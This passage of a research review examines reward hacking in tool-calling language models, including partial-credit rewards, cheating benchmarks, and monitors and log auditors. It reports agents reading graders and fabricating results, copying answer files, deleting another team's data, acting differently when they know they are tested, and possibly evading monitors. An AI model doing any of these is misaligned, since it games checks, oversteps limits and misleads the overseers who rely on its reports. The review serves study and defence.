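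The TIER experiments come closer to showing reward hacking. Without the schema term, a call that ran but gave a wrong answer still earned 2 of the remaining 7 points, and the model came to rely on a few safe tools. Lack of skill doesn't fully explain this, because the model answered one-call questions better under other rewards. Kulkarni and colleagues' remark about low answer weights also suggests reward hacking.

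The dispute is mostly about the similarity term, where the evidence of reward hacking is even weaker. None of the critics of additive partial credit compared the kinds of wrong calls models made under different rewards. Accuracy also rose under ToolRL's own reward, which it did not do in the format-only run.

Plausible calls like C could still have become more common among the remaining failures as broken calls became rarer. Gao and colleagues' model often earned less than the full reward even at the end of training, but this may be only because the calls' arguments were hard to get right.

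### Wrong calls that the reward did not cause

Training can also increase the number of well-formed wrong calls without rewarding any of them. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests models on requests for which they have either no tool at all or only irrelevant ones, so any call is a mistake. In the payment example, the user would ask the assistant to pay Ana when it has only the weather tool. Calling that tool anyway, or inventing a `send_payment` tool, would be what the paper calls tool hallucination.

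Reinforcement learning that improved a model's reasoning also made it hallucinate tool calls more often, even when the training consisted of mathematics problems and involved no tools. Hallucinated calls also became more frequent when models learned to reason by imitation, and when a model switched from answering directly to thinking step by step. Reward hacking cannot explain the last result, because the model was not trained between the two conditions. Different prompts or further training reduced the hallucinations but made the models less useful.

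Reasoning is a serious alternative to reward hacking as an explanation for why some ToolRL models got worse at abstaining from tool calls. The format term in ToolRL's reward requires reasoning in every response, and a model may reason its way to calling an irrelevant tool, regardless of the reward for that call. This can't explain every result, since two of the four ToolRL models got better at abstaining. A third possible cause is imitation training, which nearly ended abstention in the 3B Qwen model.

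An experiment could distinguish gaming from these side effects by changing only the reward for one particular mistake. The two versions of ToolRL's reward would suit this, since C, the call to the wrong payment tool, earns 2.8 under the printed formula and −2 with same-name matching. The weather call, E, earns −2 under both, so it can serve as a control. Researchers could train one copy of a model with each version and a third on mathematics alone, then count both mistakes on the same test requests.

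| Training | If reasoning causes the wrong calls | If the model exploits partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | C and E become more common | Neither becomes more common |
| Tool calls, C earns −2 | C and E become more common | C stays rare |
| Tool calls, C earns 2.8 | Same result as when C earns −2 | C becomes more common than when it earns −2, and E does not |

Both causes could act at once, in which case C would increase everywhere but most in the last row. Each version would need several runs. The researchers should also compare the models at stages of training where they make the same number of exact calls, because a model that learns more slowly makes more mistakes of every kind. They could test the trained model on choosing which of the two payment tools fits the request, with no arguments to fill in. If it picks the right tool there but still calls the wrong one when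 it has to fill in arguments, the cause is not an inability to tell the tools apart.

### Agents that exploit their graders

A larger body of evidence concerns agents that cheat on tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models a command line, Python and a set of files, and asked them to clean data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct missing records. Every task had an honest solution and possible shortcuts. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputed the results, and a separate program scanned the log of each run for cheating, so a run could count as both correct and dishonest. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, but it came across a file that held the answers for the grader and copied them.

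The models are now old. Their cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

One of the cases resembles a format reward. The task was to train a small machine-learning model and report three measures of its quality. The submission checker tested only whether the report contained three numbers and whether a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up three plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty file, which passed. Only the hidden grader detected the fabrication. The equivalent in tool calling would be a payment call with the right argument names and an invented account number, scored by a reward that doesn't depend on the argument values.

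The comparison most relevant to training is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero cheated far more in all four groups of tasks. Thaman treats this as an observation rather than a controlled experiment because the later training differed in other ways too. Reinforcement learning also doesn't make cheating inevitable, since it was part of the training of the two Claude models that never cheated on the standard tasks.

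The smallest rates deserve some caution. Each model has 60 observations in each group of tasks (ten instances of six steps), so one case of cheating would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the paper reports 0.4% for V3 in one group. Either the figures include runs the paper doesn't describe, or they are not simple proportions.

Harder versions of the tasks kept the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more on these. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8% and Opus 4.5's to 1.2%, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to mean much individually. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating jumped at a length of five, the first length at which the agent has to produce something it can't check itself.

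Thaman also tried closing off the shortcuts by restricting access to files, protecting the grader and checking each step. This cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%).

### Cheating rates in current models

The most recent public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of behaviour that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

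| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

On December 6, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relayed the finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat, mainly compared with rival companies' models. The table also suggests progress, since Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5 and the Gemini 4 models less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the estimates are considerably uncertain, and the range for Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2% to 7.8%. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for these public tests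 but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other tests from 2026 produced much higher rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes, often because the model had searched the internet for a published solution. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In Kouremetis's experiment, explicit warnings lowered the rate from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts, but four models cheated more after a warning. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it.

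How often a model cheats varies from test to test, because it also depends on the agent's instructions and its teammates' behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

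Some models may also cheat less when told they are being tested. On a different set of scenarios, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, well above Gray Swan's figures for both. In one scenario, adding a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative, since the work took only a couple of days. If they hold up, a low score on a recognizable test may understate how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

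### From exploits to partial credit

Exploiting a grader and drifting toward partial credit are different processes. The agent that made up its report did so within a single task, using what it had found out about the checker. A model can drift toward C without knowing anything about the scoring program, because the drift happens through many small training updates. The remedies also differ, since protecting the grader's files prevents an agent from copying the answers but leaves C's reward at 2.8.

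A low cheating rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's tool calls are accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra might never tamper with a test and still get an account number wrong, and Gray Swan doesn't count an honest mistake like that as cheating. Conversely, a model could fill in every argument correctly and still take a shortcut when it found one.

In Thaman's tests, cheating increased when honest work became harder and when the agent could no longer check its own output. Hedging by calling both payment tools likewise raises expected reward most when the model is least sure which one the user wants. If trained models follow that pattern, partial credit should distort their behaviour mainly on hard prompts. A benchmark of mostly easy calls could then show rising accuracy and miss the problem.

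The DeepSeek comparison also gives reason to take drift seriously, because it suggests that some kinds of reinforcement learning make a model more inclined to do whatever passes a check. It doesn't show which reward is responsible. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It isn't known whether ordinary partial credit could have this effect. The effect seems less likely to come from rewarding calls like B, which are failed attempts at what the user asked for, than from rewarding invented reports, whose only purpose is to pass.

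### What laboratories disclose

Linking frontier models' behaviour to how their tool calls were rewarded would require details of their training. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to improvements ranging from the composition of its pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, OpenAI doesn't say in the overview whether a call with the right tool but a wrong argument earned any reward. Because so many things changed at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the grading contributed.

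Some developers publish their reward formulas, including Shopee for its very large model and Nvidia's researchers for Tool-N1. However, the experiments comparing partial credit with stricter rewards used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and most did only one training run per reward. Their results may not apply to frontier models, which make far fewer elementary errors. A reward that teaches a 1.5B model to call irrelevant tools might not have that effect on a frontier model that rarely calls them in the first place. It might still do harm in cases that are hard for any model, such as when two tools take identical arguments and the user's request is ambiguous.

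## Checking a reward before, during and after training

A developer can test a reward before any model trains on it, track its components during training, and evaluate the finished model with a different grader. Researchers have documented some of these checks, while others are proposals that follow from how the rewards are calculated. The checks also differ in which of the four routes to unearned reward they catch: credit for format alone, for arguments on the wrong tool, for hedged calls, and for nearly correct values.

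### Scoring bad policies before training

The cheapest check, a proposal, is to score responses that are bad on purpose.

1. Draw a few hundred examples from the training data and sort them by whether the right response is one call, several calls or none.
2. Write a script that answers every example according to a fixed bad policy. The script can read the tool list and the reference call, so it needs no model.
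3. Score the responses with the program that training will use, since a printed formula may differ from the code.
4. Score the untrained model's ordinary responses to the same examples. These are the honest attempt.
5. Compare the averages for each kind of example. Every bad policy should score below the honest attempt.

A basic set of bad policies includes one that makes the same valid call every time, one that calls every tool at once, one that calls the right tool with random values, and one that never makes a call. Two more policies cover the remaining ways to hack the reward. One changes a single digit of the account number, and the other sends the right arguments to the wrong tool.

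Suppose an assistant has the two payment tools and the weather tool, and is scored by the ToolRL reward with same-name matching. In 80% of requests, the user wants to send or request money and gives all the details. In the other 20%, the account number is missing and the assistant should ask for it. In the honest attempt, the assistant asks when it should and gets every argument right, but picks the right payment tool only 75% of the time.

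| Policy | Complete requests | Account missing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 2.5 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Always the weather call | −2 | −3 | −2.2 |
| Every tool at once | 3.2 | −3 | 2.0 |
| Right tool, random values | 0.4 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Never a call, always a question | −3 | 4 | −1.6 |
| One wrong digit in the account | 2.8 | −3 | 1.6 |
| Right arguments, wrong payment tool | −2 | −3 | −2.2 |

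The reward passes if judged by the last column alone, but it fails on complete requests, where calling every tool and always paying the wrong account both earn more than an honest attempt. An honest attempt earns more than paying the wrong account only when it picks the right tool more than 80% of the time, and more than calling every tool only above 87%. A developer could change the reward, or first train the model by imitation until it is that accurate.

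The test is weaker at detecting credit for arguments passed to the wrong tool. Under the printed ToolRL formula, the last policy, which always picks the wrong payment tool, would earn 2.8 on complete requests and the honest attempt would earn 3.7, so the policy would pass the test. To catch this, the developer should also compare this policy with the weather call. Both use the wrong tool, so the 4.8-point difference between them comes entirely from the arguments.

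A script can only test policies that somebody has thought of, but capable models can search for other exploits. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models tried to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the graders' code. A language-model judge, with human auditing, found successful cheating in 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks had at least one exploit. Many tasks had several, so the search has to be repeated after each repair, and the repaired grader must still accept honest solutions.

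For tool calls, a developer could show a strong model the tool list and a reference call, and ask for a high-scoring response that does something the user did not want. This search might find any of the four routes. It would miss errors in the reference calls, because it uses them as the correct answers.

### Correcting for chance

A response that calls many tools will sometimes include the right one by luck. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, correct for this kind of luck in a related problem, which is how many tools to show a model before it chooses. Their metric is

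bits over random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

where P_obs is how often the shortlist contains the right tool and P_rand is how often a random shortlist of the same length would. On a logarithmic scale, this subtracts the chance result from the observed one. If one tool out of N is right and the shortlist has K tools, P_rand is K/N.

In a test with 370 tools from BFCL, a fixed shortlist of 50 contained the right tool 90.8% of the time, which is 6.7 times the chance rate, or 2.7 bits. A small agent trained with a chance-corrected reward found the right tool 90.3% of the time while showing an average of 7.4 tools, which raised the result to 5.5 bits. The correction may not explain all of the improvement, since an agent trained without it reached 88.9% with 6.4 tools.

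Repantis and colleagues use the metric to score shortlists, so applying it to calls is a proposal. Suppose a response that includes the right tool earns log₂(N/K), where K is now the number of different tools it calls, and any other response earns 0. With three tools available, one correct call earns 1.58 bits, calling both payment tools earns 0.58, and calling all three earns 0. Guessing between the two payment tools at even odds earns 0.79 on average, so hedging by calling both no longer earns more than guessing.

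With 370 tools, however, one correct call earns 8.5 bits and calling both payment tools earns 7.5. Calling both has the higher expected reward until the model is 88% sure which one is right, which is almost as bad as under ToolRL. The correction is small because two random picks from 370 tools would rarely include the right one. A better baseline would count only the tools the model might plausibly confuse. If it counted only the two payment tools, one correct call would earn 1 bit and calling both would earn 0.

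The correction also has to depend on the number of calls in each response. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so subtracting the same chance score from every response to a prompt would change nothing. At best, this check addresses only hedging between tools, because it ignores argument values.

### Logging each part during training

Two models can both average a ToolRL reward of 2.8 even if one pays the wrong account in every response, while the other makes exactly the right call in 80% of responses and calls a weather tool in the rest. They would look the same in a log of average total reward, but a log of exact matches would show 0% for the first model and 80% for the second.

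Averaging each part separately helps, but it doesn't replace counting exact matches. If tool names and values are each right half the time, half the calls may be entirely right, or none may be, because every call has one of the two wrong. Some developers, such as the PROVE team, already track the parts. The warning signs in this table are proposals.

| What to log | Warning sign | What it catches | What it misses |
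|---|---|---|---|
| Format term | Rises while exact matches stay flat | Credit for format alone | Any well-formed wrong call |
| Values in calls to the wrong tool | Become more accurate while tool choice does not | Arguments on the wrong tool | Hedged calls |
| Calls per reference call | Rises well above 1 | Hedged calls | A single wrong call |
| Execution success | Rises while exact matches stay flat | Reliance on a few safe tools | A payment to the wrong account |
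| Abstention, with and without a suitable tool | Falls when no tool fits, or rises when one does | Pointless calls and excessive refusal | Errors inside a needed call |
| Exact matches on held-out prompts | Fall while reward rises | Any route that displaces exact calls | A shift from harmless to harmful errors |

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the last warning sign in a controlled test. A 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace digits according to rules, and the grader accepted correct answers and a known kind of hack equally. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the reward rose while correctness fell. Using an audit of accepted responses to correct the training raised correctness and made hacks rarer, even when the audit covered only a quarter of those responses. This result may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the model had first learned from a mixture containing 30%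 hacks, so there were many to find.

When there is a reference call, a program can check every response for an exact match, so a partial audit is unnecessary. An audit becomes useful when the reward depends on running the calls, because someone then has to judge whether the result was what the user wanted.

### Reading the best wrong calls

Another proposal is to sort each batch by reward, set aside the exact calls, and read the highest-scoring of the rest, since these are the wrong calls that training is most likely to reinforce. Before training, a developer can do the same with 32 responses per prompt from the untrained model to see which wrong ones the reward ranks highest.

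The scoring program can also show where a wrong call's reward came from by rescoring the call with changed values. Response C sends the right arguments to the wrong payment tool. Replacing its three values with random ones lowers its reward under the printed ToolRL formula from 2.8 to −0.8, so C had received 3.6 points for values that were useless to the user. With same-name matching, the score is −2 before and after the change. Rescoring reveals credit leakage on real samples, but it can't detect a reference that looks correct but is wrong.

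*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent model, describes a similar review. The model's developers look for attempts that earned unusually high reward for little work or used tools oddly. They review each attempt in context, give every suspicious case an independent second review, and check high-risk judgments against the raw sequence of tool calls. They confirm a case only if they can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and they leave unclear cases to a person.

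That standard suits an agent that tampers with its grader, but it would miss most of what matters with partial credit. The developers count an ordinary error, such as a payment to the wrong account, as reward hacking only if the agent uses it to influence evaluation. Their main finding still applies to tool calls. The hacking they saw came mostly from defects in the tasks and graders, with little sign of strategic deception by the model.

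### Deciding when to stop

Another proposal is to write the stopping rules before the run, because the logs are of little use if the team explains away each bad number as it arrives. For example, the team might pause training when the reward has risen but exact matches on held-out prompts have fallen by more than chance would explain.

With 400 prompts and about half of them answered correctly, each measurement has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 3.5. A fall of more than seven points, or about two standard errors, is therefore reason to pause training. If the team reuses the same prompts, the noise is smaller, so a smaller fall can be enough. The format-only mathematics run would have exceeded the seven-point threshold at its first check.

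The team also needs a separate limit on the rate of serious errors, such as a maximum number of payments to the wrong person per thousand requests, because such errors can become more common even as exact matches rise. How low the limit should be depends on what the tools can do.

### Penalizing or removing flagged responses

When a monitor flags responses, the team can penalize them or leave them out of the update. An open experiment with Qwen3-4B compared these options on programming problems. The program graded each solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`, and the prompt mentioned the name. The model could replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name, though nobody told it this.

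Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of its responses. The experimenters trained it with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 problems, sampling 16 responses per problem. In every run without a safeguard, the model discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models cheated on about 79% of attempts at the test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

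The experimenters tried both options with several monitors, running each setting three times. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and removal kept it at 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised them. Removal allowed some cheating because correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the update, so the model replaced tests more and more often.

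Results varied more with imperfect monitors. The experimenters made one by flipping 10% of the perfect monitor's labels. When penalties were based on it, one of three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was correct only about 80% of the time in training, yet penalties based on it kept the cheating rate at 0%. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was correct about half the time but caught about 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on its judgments still protected against cheating, while removal failed in two of three runs. The models also learned less about programming when the monitor was poor.

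A prompt that openly invited cheating during training, which the experimenters then removed for testing, gave only partial and unreliable protection.

One failed run shows how large a penalty has to be. A correct solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for format, and the penalty was 3. A cheating response that the monitor caught kept 0.5, while one that slipped through kept 3.5. With 90% caught, cheating averaged 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer, so training still favoured it. If the monitor catches a share q of bad responses and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, the penalty must satisfy

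penalty > u / (q − f)

where u is the extra reward that the bad behaviour earns. Under ToolRL with same-name matching, calling both payment tools earns 2.4 points more than an even guess. A monitor that catches 80% of hedged calls and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones would need a penalty above 3.4.

The experiment involved a loophole that a model either uses or doesn't, whereas partial credit is more gradual. When a developer can identify a way to exploit the scoring program, changing the reward is simpler than adding a monitor. Penalties make more sense for behaviour that the program can't recognize.

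Training against a monitor also makes it less reliable as evidence. In runs that ended in cheating, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, the responses grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. There are too few runs to show that the models learned to evade the monitors, but the possibility is a good reason to keep one grader out of training.

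### Grading with separate code and altered tools

One proposed check for the finished model is a held-out grader that shares no code with the reward. If the reward ignores repeated calls because it compares sets of tool names, a grader built on the same function will ignore them too. The reference calls also need an independent check, because two separate programs that read the same wrong account number will agree on the wrong answer. People should therefore check at least a sample of the reference calls by hand. A strict independent grader marks all four routes as wrong calls, but it doesn't show whether the reward caused them.

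To test whether a model uses tool descriptions, a developer can replace `send_payment` and `request_payment` with random names and reorder their arguments, while keeping the descriptions the same. Swapping the two names is a harder test. A model that has learned to copy payment details into whatever tool is called `send_payment` will then request money from people the user wanted to pay.

Accuracy will probably fall somewhat for any model, so the drop needs to be compared with the drops for the untrained model and for a model trained on a stricter reward. The test is best at detecting poor tool choice. It can miss hedged calls, because a model that calls both tools will still include the right one. It does not detect wrong account numbers.

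### Planted exploits

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put a known opportunity to cheat into every task and record whether the agent takes it. They started with 89 command-line tasks and added an `admin` folder containing the solution and the tests. Software on the system logs every time the agent opens one of these files, so nobody has to judge its intentions from a transcript.

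The experiment tested five agents with five levels of warning, in 2,225 runs in total. The models are about a generation old. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Told there may be a vulnerability | Told there may be an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
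| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for most models but raised Gemini's. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because a developer who knew the exact vulnerability would remove it.

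The first column is harder to interpret. According to the paper, the folder contains a note telling agents not to explore it, but the note as printed only explains what the files are for. An agent that opens the files without having been warned may not be knowingly breaking a rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

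The rates are also a lower bound on cheating, since the log records only the planted exploit. On other cheating benchmarks, four of the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. A low rate on one kind of exploit is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

The method would suit tool calls, although this adaptation is a proposal. A test could offer two payment tools with the same arguments but clearly different descriptions, and mention two similar account numbers in the conversation, 4417 for Ana and 4471 for somebody else. A program could then count the responses that pay the wrong account, choose the wrong tool or call both tools. These counts would cover three of the four routes, and adding the weather tool would cover the fourth. The counts would still need to be compared with those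 from a model that doesn't exploit the reward, because such a model also makes some of these mistakes.

### Learned graders

A learned grader is a model that scores a call without seeing the reference, so it is useful for requests that have no stored answer. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of these graders and a benchmark for them, FC-RewardBench. The benchmark has 1,500 requests from BFCL, each with a correct call and a wrong one, and a grader passes an item if it scores the correct call higher. Wrong argument values account for 650 of the errors, wrong tools for 403 and the wrong number of calls for 245.

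General-purpose reward models had mixed results on it. Large language models acting as judges all exceeded 80%, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of ToolRM did better. The researchers trained these versions on 180,000 pairs, in which 11 open models wrote the wrong calls. The researchers replaced tool and argument names with random strings so that those 11 models couldn't repeat calls from their training data.

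They also used the 14-billion-parameter grader to pick the best of 32 responses from a small Qwen3 model, and compared the errors with those in the model's ordinary responses.

| Error | Ordinary response | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 321 | 231 |
| Call made when no tool fits | 185 | 210 |
| Malformed output | 86 | 34 |
| Wrong tool | 62 | 39 |
| Wrong number of calls | 21 | 9 |
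| All errors | 742 | 573 |

The grader reduced nearly every kind of error but favoured unneeded calls. FC-RewardBench would not have revealed this, because none of its error categories covers calling a tool when none fits. Such examples also made up only 10,000 of the 180,000 training pairs. Using the grader as a training reward would probably produce a model that calls tools too often.

A different paper with the same short title, *ToolRM* (2025), objects that FC-RewardBench covers only single-turn tasks and that its wrong calls are too easy to spot. The objection is partly justified, because two versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote 687 of the benchmark's 1,500 wrong calls. This paper's own benchmark takes its wrong calls from seven strong models on multi-turn tasks. Those errors are more like the ones a model would make near the end of training, such as a plausible but wrong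 account number.

### Language models as log auditors

Agents produce more logs than people can read, so developers increasingly use language models to search them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes several tools for this and mentions a seven-step method for building a scanner. The main public test data come from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It assembled 10,919 labelled agent transcripts, including 103 in which a model cheated without being prompted to, and released 7,179 of the transcripts. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs.

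Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test in October with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5% threshold, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts detection of reward hacking at about 98%, with three false alarms for every two real catches.

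A 5% false-alarm rate produces that ratio when about 3% of runs contain cheating, and the ratio gets worse if cheating is rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of overstating success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring in about as many. At a prevalence of 2%, an audit of 10,000 sessions would catch 196 of 200 real cases and raise 490 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is but not yet suitable where nearly every case must be caught.

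Auditors do much worse without the right evidence. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged 40 transcripts using only the task, the agent's actions and the outcome. It missed 65% of the cheating and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. A transcript shows what the agent tried, but an auditor also needs the grader's code and records to tell whether the attempt affected the score.

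*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), the closest test to tool calling, shows how easily an auditor can mistake failure for cheating. It gave an agent ten tools for reconciling orders with delivery records. The agent's visible score was the share of orders marked complete, so it could cheat by dropping difficult orders or marking unfinished ones complete. To label each run, a program replayed it, undid any manipulation, and checked whether the score fell. The 60 runs included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures.

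| Monitor | Attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, prompt listing two forbidden actions | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Two simple rules were better than every language model tested at finding the exploits the rules were written for. Kezendirane then scripted an exploit that no rule or prompt named, in which the agent added easy extra orders to raise the share of orders completed. Gemini usually described the extra work accurately but did not flag it in any of 30 runs. The Llama monitor, given the full log, flagged all 25 exploit runs in the second batch and none of 25 honest runs, but its explanations described things that had not happened.

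Most checks on partial-credit rewards should be rule-based. A program with the reference call can count wrong tools, extra calls and wrong values exactly. Auditors then don't have to guess whether a swapped digit was a mistake or a habit that the reward taught, which a single log can't show. Language models are more useful for reviewing what the rules don't explain, such as high-scoring calls that match no known way of exploiting the reward.
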